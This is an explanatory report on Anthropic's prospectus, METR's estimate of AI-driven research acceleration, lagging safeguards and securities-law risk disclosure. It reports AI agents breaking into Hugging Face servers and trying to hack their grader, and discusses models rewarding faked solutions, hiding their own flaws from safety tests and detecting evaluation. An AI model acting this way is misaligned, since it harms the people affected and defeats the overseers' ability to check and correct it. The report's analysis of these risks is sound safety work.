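Still, AI may be contributing substantially now. Progress from a new training method usually gets harder as developers use up the easy gains, so AI assistance could be what has kept Anthropic's pace high since. METR believes something close to this, but its evidence is not public. The next year of scores should help show which explanation is right. If AI is the main cause and its help keeps growing, the pace should rise well above double. A steady pace would fit nostalgebraist's explanation better.

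### Whether Anthropic has doubled its pace by its own definition

METR's "twice as fast" and the doubling in Anthropic's policy use different baselines. METR compares the current pace with an average over recent months, while the policy compares it with the rate expected without significant help from AI and the fastest rate over an extended period without such help. The policy's older baseline was 2018 to 2024, and METR's covers only the last ten months of that period.

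Dividing METR's figure by the policy's baseline, with METR's baseline counted as 1, converts it to the policy's terms. A pace of 1.9 would be a doubling if the policy's baseline were 0.95 or lower. The table gives the results for METR's main estimate and for the low and high figures that would not have surprised METR.

| Assumption | Policy's baseline | Pace 1.3 | Pace 1.9 | Pace 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
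| METR's period is a fair baseline | 1 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| AI already supplied a tenth of the pace in that period | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| The fastest extended stretch was 20 percent above the average | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| The baseline includes the 20 percent of the speed-up not due to AI | 1.06 to 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

Anthropic is below the threshold on every row if the true figure is 1.3 and above it on every row if the figure is 3. At 1.9, whether it is above the threshold depends on the baseline. The tenth and the 20 percent in the middle rows are only illustrations, but the slow stretch before late 2025 is a reason to think Anthropic's fastest earlier period was above METR's average.

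The last row applies the strictest test, which is whether AI has doubled the pace by itself. With AI responsible for 80 percent of the increase, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times METR's baseline to meet that test. Anthropic's policy probably does not require this, and METR's 80 percent easily counts as a substantial part of the increase.

Cotra's conclusion that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold is therefore reasonable but not certain. Cotra treats "about twice" as a doubling, which is fair for such a rough estimate. The conclusion also depends on METR's period having been about as fast as any extended stretch before AI was contributing much. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic is nowhere near the threshold, because the company would have reached even the new pace without much help from AI.

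The two comparisons may also measure different things, since Anthropic's threshold is about aggregate capabilities and METR's conclusion is about well-specified tasks. If well-specified tasks made up half of what AI can do and were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, while more open-ended work was improving only 1.3 times as fast, aggregate capabilities would be improving 1.6 times as fast.

METR's fixed dates make steady acceleration easier to detect. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that if the baseline keeps moving forward, a company that accelerates steadily may never show a break in the trend. A company that got 20 percent faster every year would double its pace in about four years, yet never be more than 20 percent faster than the year before. Anthropic's policy has no fixed dates, but it guards against this problem by excluding from the baseline any year in which AI contributed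 significantly.

METR's figure of 1.9 also covers progress only up to October, while an expected doubling is enough to meet Anthropic's threshold. The company's 10 November determination could therefore be right even if the measured pace was still slightly below double. The policy also requires further acceleration to be likely. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent it, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

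### What Anthropic redacted

METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to say where redactions affected its findings, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR told readers they would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

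Much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible readings, and even the METR and Anthropic researchers who had seen all of it were unsure how to interpret it. Publishing it would let outsiders test explanations such as nostalgebraist's, but it might not settle the argument.

Anthropic did not immediately comment when Chan and Huamani asked. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, later posted on X that he agreed with much of what METR concluded. In the post, which Brinsa cites from an Associated Press report, he said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that the size of the effect was hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

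This is a fairly good reason to redact a training method, but less clearly a reason to redact all the evidence on how much of the acceleration comes from AI, since some of that evidence might reveal little about how to build a better model. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material is of each kind. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought them worth accepting if the alternative was no report, and he suggested that Congress ask to see the full version.

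Anthropic had to read the reports to redact them before publication. Some of its staff therefore probably knew roughly what METR had concluded when the company told investors on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR has since published evidence that does not depend on Anthropic's internal records. On 20 November, the day after the shares began trading, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on METR's own tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Outsiders still need Anthropic's cooperation to learn how much faster its researchers work with unreleased models, because tests of public models cannot show this.

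## How safeguards could fall behind, and what pushes against slowing down

METR published its view of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, 113 days after the date it was judging. If Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, as METR estimated, it made more progress in those 113 days than it would have made in seven months at the earlier pace. Even after that delay, METR could say only that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the acceleration threshold by July.

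Safeguards can fall behind because of delays like this, or because a model passes an undetected flaw on to the models it helps build.

### How a delay in measurement adds up

When a company finishes training a model, it can find out within days or weeks how well the model writes code or solves problems. Finding out how much the model will speed up research takes longer, because that depends on how staff use it, and the effect shows up mainly in the next model, which they build with its help.

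The dates and durations in this example are invented.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Model A finishes training |
| 15 January | After two weeks of tests, staff start using Model A for research |
| 15 April | Staff finish designing Model B with Model A's help and start training it |
| 15 June | Model B finishes training |
| 1 July | Model B's test scores are ready, and staff start using it for research |
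| 15 July | Analysts conclude from the scores that Model A sped up research |

The company learns in mid-July how Model A has affected its research since mid-January. By then Model B has been in use for two weeks, with no data yet on its effect. One high score could also be a fluke. If the company waits for Model C's score to confirm the trend, and Model C takes as long to build as Model B did, it won't know until the end of December, nearly a year after staff started using Model A.

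The same six-month delay covers more progress as research speeds up. While waiting for the data, the company makes six months of progress at the baseline pace, the equivalent of twelve months at twice that pace, and eighteen at three times. It may then have to control a much more capable model with safeguards designed for the last one whose effect it has measured.

Faster research could shorten the delay a little, because Model B would arrive sooner. If AI halved the three months of design work, the delay would fall to four and a half months. At twice the baseline pace, that is still enough time for nine months of progress. The other steps are harder to shorten, because training is limited by the speed of the chips and people have to interpret the results.

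Companies have faster indicators, such as staff surveys and counts of code, but these are poor guides to the pace of progress. Companies must therefore choose between acting on weak evidence and waiting for better evidence. Anthropic, which admits it has missed an acceleration before, partly avoids this problem by counting an expected doubling as well as a measured one.

AI can speed up safety research too, and safeguards would not need to fall behind if it did so as much as it speeds up everything else. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that researchers learn a great deal from today's models about how to build AI well and what can go wrong. But some safety work is hard to speed up. It can take weeks of ordinary use to see how a model behaves, and researchers who use a model to check its own safety also have to work out how far to trust its answers.

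### Flaws that pass from one model to the next

The October prospectus already warned that a flaw in current models could spread into later versions and compound. This could happen even if research were slow and Anthropic measured its pace perfectly.

A model can influence its successor in several ways. Amodei (2026) points out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI companies have used models to write data-filtering code for years. Filtering decides what the next model learns from, so a bad filter can leave in examples of unwanted behaviour. A model may also grade its successor's answers during training. If it can't tell a real solution from a fake one that passes the tests, it will reward the successor for faking. A model that writes safety tests may leave out problems it fails to recognise in itself.

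None of this requires bad intentions, but a model with goals of its own could do the same things deliberately and would be harder to catch.

Suppose a company's checks miss a certain flaw one time in five. If the company designs independent checks for each generation of AI models, the flaw gets through three generations less than 1 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If the flawed model and its successors design the checks, and all have the same blind spot, a flaw that gets through once will get through every time, so it survives all three generations 20 percent of the time. Adding more checks with the same blind spot does little to lower that figure.

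AI agents can also target the systems that grade them. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July also tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. If they had succeeded and OpenAI had used those grades to train another model, the training could have rewarded the new model for the same behaviour.

Later training may remove a flaw. A company that discovers one can also rebuild from an earlier model if it knows which data and code the flawed model touched. The central logs that Anthropic plans under its safety policy would help trace this. Amodei also wants outside evaluators to examine how companies train their models as well as the finished products. This is sensible because a bad grading rule may be easier to spot than its effects on a model that can detect when people are testing it.

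### The delays so far

The policy update Anthropic was considering could require human approval for important research decisions. That rule would work even if nobody had measured the pace of research, because a person could refuse to go ahead until the data were in. But if the model prepares the evidence for the decision, the person approving it may see only what the model detected. Delays matter because they give people time to check for themselves.

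Anthropic has delayed its models several times. In October, Amodei said that the company had held back Mythos for four months for safety (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). On 30 November he announced that it had put off pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, for its next model. That delay is at least six weeks, from November to January (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Both figures come from Amodei, who was defending the company's strategy both times.

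The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) also reports that Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones.

| Measure | Length | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back Mythos | Four months | Release of the model |
| Starting pretraining later | At least six weeks | The next model |
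| Postponing full internal deployment | Not given | Wider use of a new model by staff |
| Waiting period for new frontier models | 14 days | Research that uses the new model to improve future ones |

The four-month delay was the longest but probably did the least to address AI speeding up its own development. Delaying a release protects the public from misuse and gives the company time to improve its safeguards, but staff can keep using the model in their research. The other three measures affect the development cycle directly.

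Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the training delay. The delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The time was useful, but the fixes also show that the company had been building frontier models on systems with thousands of unfixed problems. How worrying that is depends on how many were serious, which can't be determined from the total alone. Amodei promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

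### What a waiting period can do

Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a qualified agency extend it substantially. He calls Anthropic's 14-day wait an experiment and a "first small step".

Staff can keep working with the previous model while they wait, so research does not stop. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one did, then a wait of *w* days sets research back by

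delay = *w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

For example, if the new model makes research 20 percent faster, work that takes staff 14 days with the old model would take about 11.7 days with the new one. The wait therefore delays their work by about 2.3 days.

| Waiting period | New model makes research 20% faster | New model makes research twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.3 days lost | 7 days lost |
| 60 days | 10 days lost | 30 days lost |
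| 90 days | 15 days lost | 45 days lost |

A 14-day wait therefore hardly slows research now. The slowdown may be even smaller if Anthropic would have spent some of that time testing the model anyway.

The wait would matter much more if AI systems could build their successors very quickly. Without a wait, a model that could design and train a better one in a day could start a chain of hundreds of generations in a year. A 14-day wait would limit the chain to 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait to about six, and a 90-day wait to about four. This fits Amodei's stated aim of stopping the process "accelerating out of control", and it is why he calls the wait a speed limit.

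But a waiting period limits only how quickly each model can contribute to the next. Amodei says it would be dangerous for any company to let AI build its successors without human intervention or understanding, and he offers the waiting period as a way to set a limit. Under that rule, a company could still let a model build its successor entirely alone, wait 60 days, and then let the successor do the same. People would have two months to examine each new model, but the rule would not require them to understand it. The rule would need a second condition about human understanding, which is much harder to define than a number of days.

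A wait of 14 or even 90 days is also too short to solve the measurement problem. In the example with Models A and B, the company needed six months to see how a model had affected its research. During the wait there would be nothing to measure, because nobody would be using the model for that research. The time is better suited to looking for flaws before the model can pass them on.

### Competition and computing commitments

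Anthropic has strong commercial reasons not to slow down. In Mowshowitz's reading of the October prospectus, the company says it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop".

If two companies start level and one doubles its pace with AI's help, after six months it will have made a year of progress and the other only six months' worth. The slower company would need another six months to reach the point its rival had already reached. Ortutay reports Amodei's view that the American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Six months could therefore be enough for a leading company to fall behind. Customers would then have reason to switch, leaving it with less money for computing power and research.

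Every company can make the same argument about the others, so they may all speed up even if they would all prefer to go slower. An agreement or a law could solve this problem, but one company acting alone probably could not.

Anthropic's computing bill adds to the pressure against slowing down. On 2 November it disclosed $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, which cover about two decades, according to Rijo. That is about 13 times its annual revenue of roughly $68 billion at the third-quarter rate. The $70 billion due in the next twelve months slightly exceeds that revenue. Anthropic can afford it, with $146.6 billion available at the end of September and revenue still growing quickly. But it made these commitments assuming it would keep growing, and it would owe most of the money even if it stopped developing better models.

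Mowshowitz put the commitments at roughly $800 billion in October and thought Anthropic would need still more compute. Anthropic can use chips that are not training a new model to serve customers or run safety experiments, so a delay of a few weeks would waste little. But a long pause risks leaving it selling old models while its rivals sell better ones.

The Straits Times attributes the gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends partly to investor pressure. But shareholders have little formal power to apply this pressure. According to the cover of the amended prospectus, the co-founders' special share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. If the co-founders and the trust agreed to slow down, ordinary shareholders could not outvote them. Investors could still sell their shares, which would make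 raising money more expensive for Anthropic and reduce the value of its employees' stock.

### "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's essays

In July 2026, employees of several AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the public list saved on 28 July (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The largest groups were from Anthropic (533), OpenAI (330) and Google (191).

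The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow down, but did not ask anyone to do so immediately. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers reach a specified level of capability, either in the United States alone or internationally.

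Amodei adopted the phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic and the industry, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe and having outside evaluators confirm that they have. He writes that a slowdown made little sense to him in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

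One of two things that changed Amodei's mind was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The other was the pace of progress. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, he wrote, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He was describing the whole industry, but said this was starting to happen at Anthropic too. Seven weeks later, Anthropic told its investors only that it "may imminently" reach the acceleration threshold. The two statements are compatible, since progress can speed up a lot without doubling, but the essay gave a much stronger impression of acceleration.

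Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

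Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. The second step requires other companies and, for some measures, the government. Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging", probably because competitors can break competition law by agreeing to hold back their products. The third step depends on governments. In November he welcomed a US–Chinese hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is a start but doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

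Evaluators don't slow a company down either, but they can check its claim to have slowed down. That makes them a good first step if others follow. After reading the October prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would do nothing beyond this unless the whole industry did. That was a fair reading then, but the delays announced on 30 November went somewhat further.

| Measure | What Anthropic does alone | What Amodei wants for the whole industry |
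|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Already working with them | A legal requirement |
| Wait before a new model helps build others | 14 days | 60 to 90 days at first |
| Delays to training | At least six weeks for one model | A ban on training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety improves to match |
| Limit on the overall rate of progress | None | Limits agreed among companies in democracies, then internationally if possible |

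The other parts of his proposed law are risk assessments for commercial models and mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license.

### Whether going ahead is responsible

In June, Anthropic argued against pausing alone. According to Quartz (2026), it reasoned that if one laboratory stopped, another would take the lead, and the world would be no closer to deciding together what to do. A credible slowdown would need several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others.

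Amodei also makes a more positive argument, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He argues that a company can show it is possible to adopt careful practices and still succeed, which leads competitors to copy them. For example, when people accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become more interested in the practice. This only works if Anthropic builds models good enough to attract people who could work anywhere. He also rejects a general halt because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first and thinks it is possible to build AI safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop.

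In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that when Anthropic races to build powerful AI, it pushes its rivals to race too. They may copy its safety practices, but they also try to match its speed. This is a bad trade if the practices are not good enough, and he considers them "woefully inadequate". He also notes that Amodei admits a company can influence others without being in first place, though Amodei thinks the influence is weaker from behind. Amodei also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

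Neither of them measures the two effects, so it's hard to say which is bigger. The hiring story is plausible but comes from the person who benefits most from it. There is some evidence that other companies are open to acting together. The Straits Times reported in September that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported a voluntary slowdown. Amodei could fairly take this as a sign that his example is working. It also weakens the case for going ahead, which depends on the assumption that rivals would continue regardless.

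In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) thinks the company's conduct makes no sense given what it believes. He argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid that, whatever others do. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude remain before people lose control, six 14-day waits would give humanity 84 more days. He calls his assumptions optimistic, including the assumption that no progress happens during the waits. If staff keep working with the old model during each wait, and each new model would have made research 20 percent faster, the six waits add only about 14 days.

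His principle assumes that stopping Anthropic would delay the catastrophe, but if a competitor is three months behind and does not slow down, the direct delay is about three months, close to the 84 days that Häggström finds so inadequate. So the case for Anthropic stopping on its own has to rest mainly on how governments and competitors would respond. If the leading company gave up an enormous business because it thought the work was too dangerous, they might take the danger more seriously than they would after another essay.

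Häggström supports this strategy, which its advocates call SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". It was debated in late November, after the blogger Scott Alexander argued against it in *Against SURA*. Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, defended it. Whether it would work is very uncertain. Governments might respond with strict rules, or customers might move to OpenAI. Anthropic would also lose much of its influence over how other companies build AI, and could not easily regain its position if the strategy failed.

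Anthropic therefore doesn't necessarily contradict its own warning just by going ahead, since a company can believe that a technology is very dangerous and that things would be worse if it left the field. There is more tension between its business plan and Amodei's view of full automation. If Mowshowitz reads the prospectus correctly, Anthropic thinks it needs to close the loop to survive, while its chief executive thinks it would be dangerous to let AI build its successors without human intervention and understanding. These views are compatible only if people continue to understand and control the work as AI does more of it, and the company has told investors that this may become difficult.

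Competition also does little to explain why Anthropic chose 14 days. If a new model made research 20 percent faster, a 60-day wait would set Anthropic back about ten days per generation, which is small compared with a gap of a few months between companies. These losses would add up over several generations, and each would be three times as large if the new model doubled the speed of research. But Anthropic could probably adopt the wait that Amodei recommends for one model without losing its position, and then decide whether it could do so again.

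## Why securities law draws such a warning into a prospectus

A company selling shares to the American public must first disclose the important risks, and buyers can sue if it misstates or omits them. Anthropic therefore has legal reasons to warn that its safeguards might fall behind, even though a company that has committed $895.4 billion to growth has little commercial reason to do so.

### The duty to disclose material risks

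Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on what a filing must contain apart from the accounts, requires a company to discuss the "material factors" that make an investment in it speculative or risky. The company must give each risk its own heading and explain concisely, in plain English, how the risk affects the company or its shares, according to FindLaw's *(Item 105) Risk factors*. If the discussion is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of two pages or less. Anthropic's discussion was about six times the 15-page threshold.

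A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it important. The Supreme Court adopted this test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), adding that the fact should significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about merger talks that a company had denied having, the court held that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on how likely it is and how much it would matter.

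An unlikely disaster can therefore be material. Anthropic's valuation in June was $965 billion. A 1 percent chance of losing all of it would be an expected loss of $9.65 billion, 17 times its third-quarter operating loss. Courts don't do this calculation, but it shows why a company's lawyers would not leave out a risk just because it will probably never happen.

Smaller failures matter to investors too. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes the analyst Rolfes, who calls AI safety failures "a real investment risk" but sees them mainly as operational problems that grow as AI agents get more autonomy. They could lead to lawsuits, tighter regulation, slower product launches or a loss of trust among business customers. Crossing the acceleration threshold is material in a similar way, but it could also benefit shareholders, since faster research may produce better products.

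Some of the odd tone of these documents also comes from the requirement to explain how a risk affects the company. In February, nearly nine months before Anthropic's public filing, Ervine (2026) wondered in a securities-law blog post, *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's 'Judgment Day'?*, how AI companies would address the risk of human extinction in their filings. A quick search of existing filings turned up only mild warnings that AI raises ethical issues and could hurt a company's reputation. Ervine joked that this meant investors could lose money if customers came to think the company's AI might destroy humanity, then conceded that this was probably the right answer.

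The SEC last rewrote Item 105 in 2020, when it replaced "most significant" factors with "material" ones. It wanted shorter discussions with fewer generic risks, as the National Law Review explains. In 2026 it began reviewing all of Regulation S-K and asked for comments by 13 April, according to JD Supra's *SEC Proposes Comprehensive Reform Of Regulation S-K*, but the detailed proposal it published on 13 November was about executive pay. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that the existing requirements stay in force for now. The SEC does not appear to have changed Item 105 before Anthropic's listing.

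### What a wrong or missing statement can cost

Companies take the duty seriously largely because of Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 (*Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*). Buyers can sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact, or if it omitted one that the rules required or that was needed to keep the rest of the text from being misleading. They do not have to prove that anyone intended to deceive them. Those who buy in roughly the first year also do not have to show that the statement influenced their purchase, so they can sue without having read all 93 pages.

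| Who is liable | Defence based on having taken care |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | None |
| Directors, and officers who signed | They investigated reasonably, and had reasonable grounds to believe the text was true and complete |
| Underwriters | The same, and each one's liability normally stops at the total price of the shares it underwrote |
| Accountants | The same, for the parts they certified |

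In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court called the issuing company's liability "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements". Trying hard to get the facts right would not be a defense, but Anthropic could still win by showing that a statement was true or immaterial, that the buyer already knew about the error, or that the share price fell for some other reason.

Everyone else has the defence in the right-hand column, usually called due diligence, which requires the care a prudent person would take in managing their own property. Directors and underwriters can largely rely on an accountant for audited accounts, but they have to look into statements about the pace of AI research themselves, because no comparable profession certifies them. So Anthropic's 22 underwriters had a financial reason to ask how the company measured the pace of its research and what METR,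 which was finishing its study in late October, had found. Lawyers probably did much of the questioning. The cover of Anthropic's first amendment lists the company's own law firm, Wilson Sonsini, and Freshfields, which presumably acted for the underwriters.

Damages are usually the difference between what the buyer paid, counted only up to the offer price of $83, and what the shares later sold for or were worth when the buyer sued. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) puts the first trade on 19 November at $111.50. The selling prices in this table are invented.

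| Bought at | Sold before suing at | Actual loss per share | Most the buyer can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83 | $60 | $23 | $23 |
| $111.50 | $60 | $51.50 | $23 |
| $111.50 | $90 | $21.50 | Nothing |

Investors bought 980 million shares in the offering at $83 each, so damages could reach at most about $81.3 billion, if the shares became worthless and the misstatement caused the whole loss. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, and nobody has a claim worth bringing while the price stays above $83. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023) that buyers on the open market also have to show that their shares were among those sold under the misleading registration statement. This gets harder once insiders start selling other shares.

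Under Section 12 of the same act, someone who buys shares through a misleading prospectus can return them to the seller and get the price back with interest. The seller is not liable if it proves that it could not have discovered the error with reasonable care. The act voids any agreement to waive these protections.

Buyers must sue within a year of when they discovered the error or should have discovered it, and Section 11 claims expire three years after the offering. If faster AI research causes a disaster in 2031, it will be too late to sue under Section 11 over how Anthropic described the danger in 2026. Ervine also asks who could sue after human extinction. The law therefore puts the most pressure on a company to be accurate about problems that could arise within about three years, such as crossing the threshold.

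Section 11 also applies to the text as it stood when the registration statement took effect, on 18 November. Before then, Anthropic could correct a misleading sentence from October with few consequences.

### Why forecasts get little protection in a first offering

Companies that are already public have a strong defence when a forecast turns out wrong. Congress created it in 1995, and it appears in the U.S. Code under *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*. This safe harbour protects a company from liability if it labels the forecast as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could make the forecast wrong. Even without the warnings, the company is protected unless the person suing proves that an executive knew the forecast was false or misleading.

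Anthropic could not use the statutory defence for forward-looking statements because it covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC and excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, though Congress let the SEC make exceptions. The statute also defines forward-looking statements mostly in terms of finances and management's plans, so the definition may not cover a forecast about research speed. No such rule protects statements about past events.

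Amanda Rose, a law professor, argued in a letter to the SEC about a different rule that the exclusion stops nearly all public projections by management when companies go public. If she is right, a company going public has reason to keep quiet about how well it expects to do, even though it must describe what could go wrong. Anthropic's statement about the threshold is a little unusual because in it Anthropic warns of a danger and also tells investors that it expects its models to improve much faster.

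A company can still rely on the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, which judges developed. Under it, a court can dismiss a claim over an optimistic forecast if the company included enough specific warnings that no reasonable investor would have relied on the forecast. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) describes the doctrine as an important defence where the statutory one is unavailable, though standards vary between courts.

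A well-known example is a 1993 decision about Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. The bond prospectus stated a belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but it didn't. Bondholders sued and lost, because the prospectus had also described in detail why the casino might fail. The appeals court stressed that warnings must be substantive and tailored to the forecast, so a general remark that all investments carry risk would not have been enough.

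Anthropic therefore has a reason to be specific. Elsewhere in the prospectus, it presented AI that improves AI as the core of its business plan. If that plan goes badly, a detailed warning about losing track of its own research will be the best evidence that the company never promised safe and steady progress.

### Risks that have already happened

A warning helps a company only if it doesn't hide a problem that already exists. In a 1996 case, a federal judge in New York compared a company that hides a known problem behind a mild warning to a hiker who warns a companion about a ditch when he knows the Grand Canyon is one foot away. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has since applied this idea to technology companies in two decisions.

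The first case was against Google's parent, Alphabet (2021). Google had found a bug in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data for about three years. Staff warned in an internal memo that regulators would take an interest if the exposure became public. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors that its risk factors, which included the possibility of such failures, had not materially changed. The court let the shareholders' claim over those reports go ahead, even though Google had already fixed the bug. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

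The Facebook case (2023) went further. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that improper access to users' data could harm its business. Shareholders alleged that Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had misused the data of millions of people. Facebook replied that it had warned about harm to its business, which had not happened yet. The majority rejected this argument because the misuse had already occurred and Facebook had described it as something that might occur. One judge disagreed, reading the warning as Facebook did.

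The Supreme Court agreed to review the case, heard argument in November 2024 and dismissed the appeal about two weeks later without deciding the question, so the Ninth Circuit's decision still stands in that circuit. The Sixth Circuit had taken a different view in a 2015 case about the restaurant company Yum. It said risk factors are about the future, so investors should not read them as an account of what has already happened.

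Anthropic is headquartered in San Francisco, where the Ninth Circuit's rule applies. If a significant acceleration had already happened, Anthropic's October sentence that it "may not identify" one until afterwards would have had the same form as the warnings in the Facebook and Alphabet cases. Anthropic would also have been in a weaker position than either company, because those cases were fraud claims, in which shareholders must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. Section 11 requires no such proof.

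This is probably why Anthropic changed the sentence to admit that it had "in the past not identified" an acceleration, though the company has not explained the change. It may instead have finished analysing its summer data that week. SEC staff may also have asked for the change, since they often tell companies to rewrite hypothetical risks that have come true. The SEC normally waits at least 20 business days after a registration statement takes effect before publishing its correspondence with the company, so any letters to Anthropic should appear from about 17 December.

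A court might still have found the October wording harmless. Anthropic would have argued that spotting a trend late is not a loss, and that no reasonable investor would have cared. But the company could avoid that argument with a few words, and defending a lawsuit over a share sale of this size could cost many millions of dollars.

*Considerations for Preparing Your 2025 Form 10-K* (2026), from the law firm Gibson Dunn, instead advises companies to state at the start of their risk factors that these reflect management's beliefs about the future and assert no facts about past events. Anthropic's admission asserts a fact about a past event, so such a disclaimer would have contradicted it.

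The same reasoning may explain why, on 10 November, Anthropic removed the sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as over the threshold. The sentence was probably still true, but a true statement can mislead if it leaves out something important. Readers might have concluded from it that Anthropic was still below a threshold it had now decided it had met.

### "May imminently meet" as a statement of opinion

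An estimate about future models can't be true or false in the same way as an account of the past. The leading case on such statements is *Omnicare* (2015), in which the Supreme Court considered how Section 11 applies to opinions. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal. The government later sued the company, alleging that some of these contracts involved kickbacks.

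The court decided that an opinion does not break the law merely because it turns out to be wrong. Investors can sue over one in three situations:

- The company did not really hold the opinion.
- The opinion contained a factual claim that was untrue.
- The company left out facts about how it had reached the opinion, and these conflicted with what a reasonable investor would assume.

To illustrate the last of these, the court imagined a company that says it believes its conduct is legal without having asked a lawyer.

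For the forecast of 2 November, the first condition requires that Anthropic sincerely thought it might soon cross the threshold. Anthropic also made a factual claim by attributing the forecast to "internal estimates and expectations for future models". If no such estimates existed, or if they put the crossing several years away, the statement would have been untrue even if the executives sincerely believed it.

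The hardest question is what Anthropic had to disclose about its evidence. A reasonable investor would assume that the company had analysed its data, and METR's account of its access supports that assumption. The investor might also want to know that informed people disagreed and that some thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. But the court pointed out in *Omnicare* that investors do not expect every fact a company knows to support its opinion, so Anthropic probably did not have to disclose ordinary disagreement among researchers. The phrase "may imminently meet" would have been much harder to defend if most of Anthropic's analysts had concluded by 2 November that the company was already over the threshold.

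A court is unlikely to rule on that sentence, because Anthropic replaced it before the registration statement took effect. The replacement, the determination of 10 November, is partly factual, since the company did make that decision. But whether the decision was right depends on forecasts, so that part is an opinion and *Omnicare* would still apply to it.

### Why silence was risky after so many public warnings

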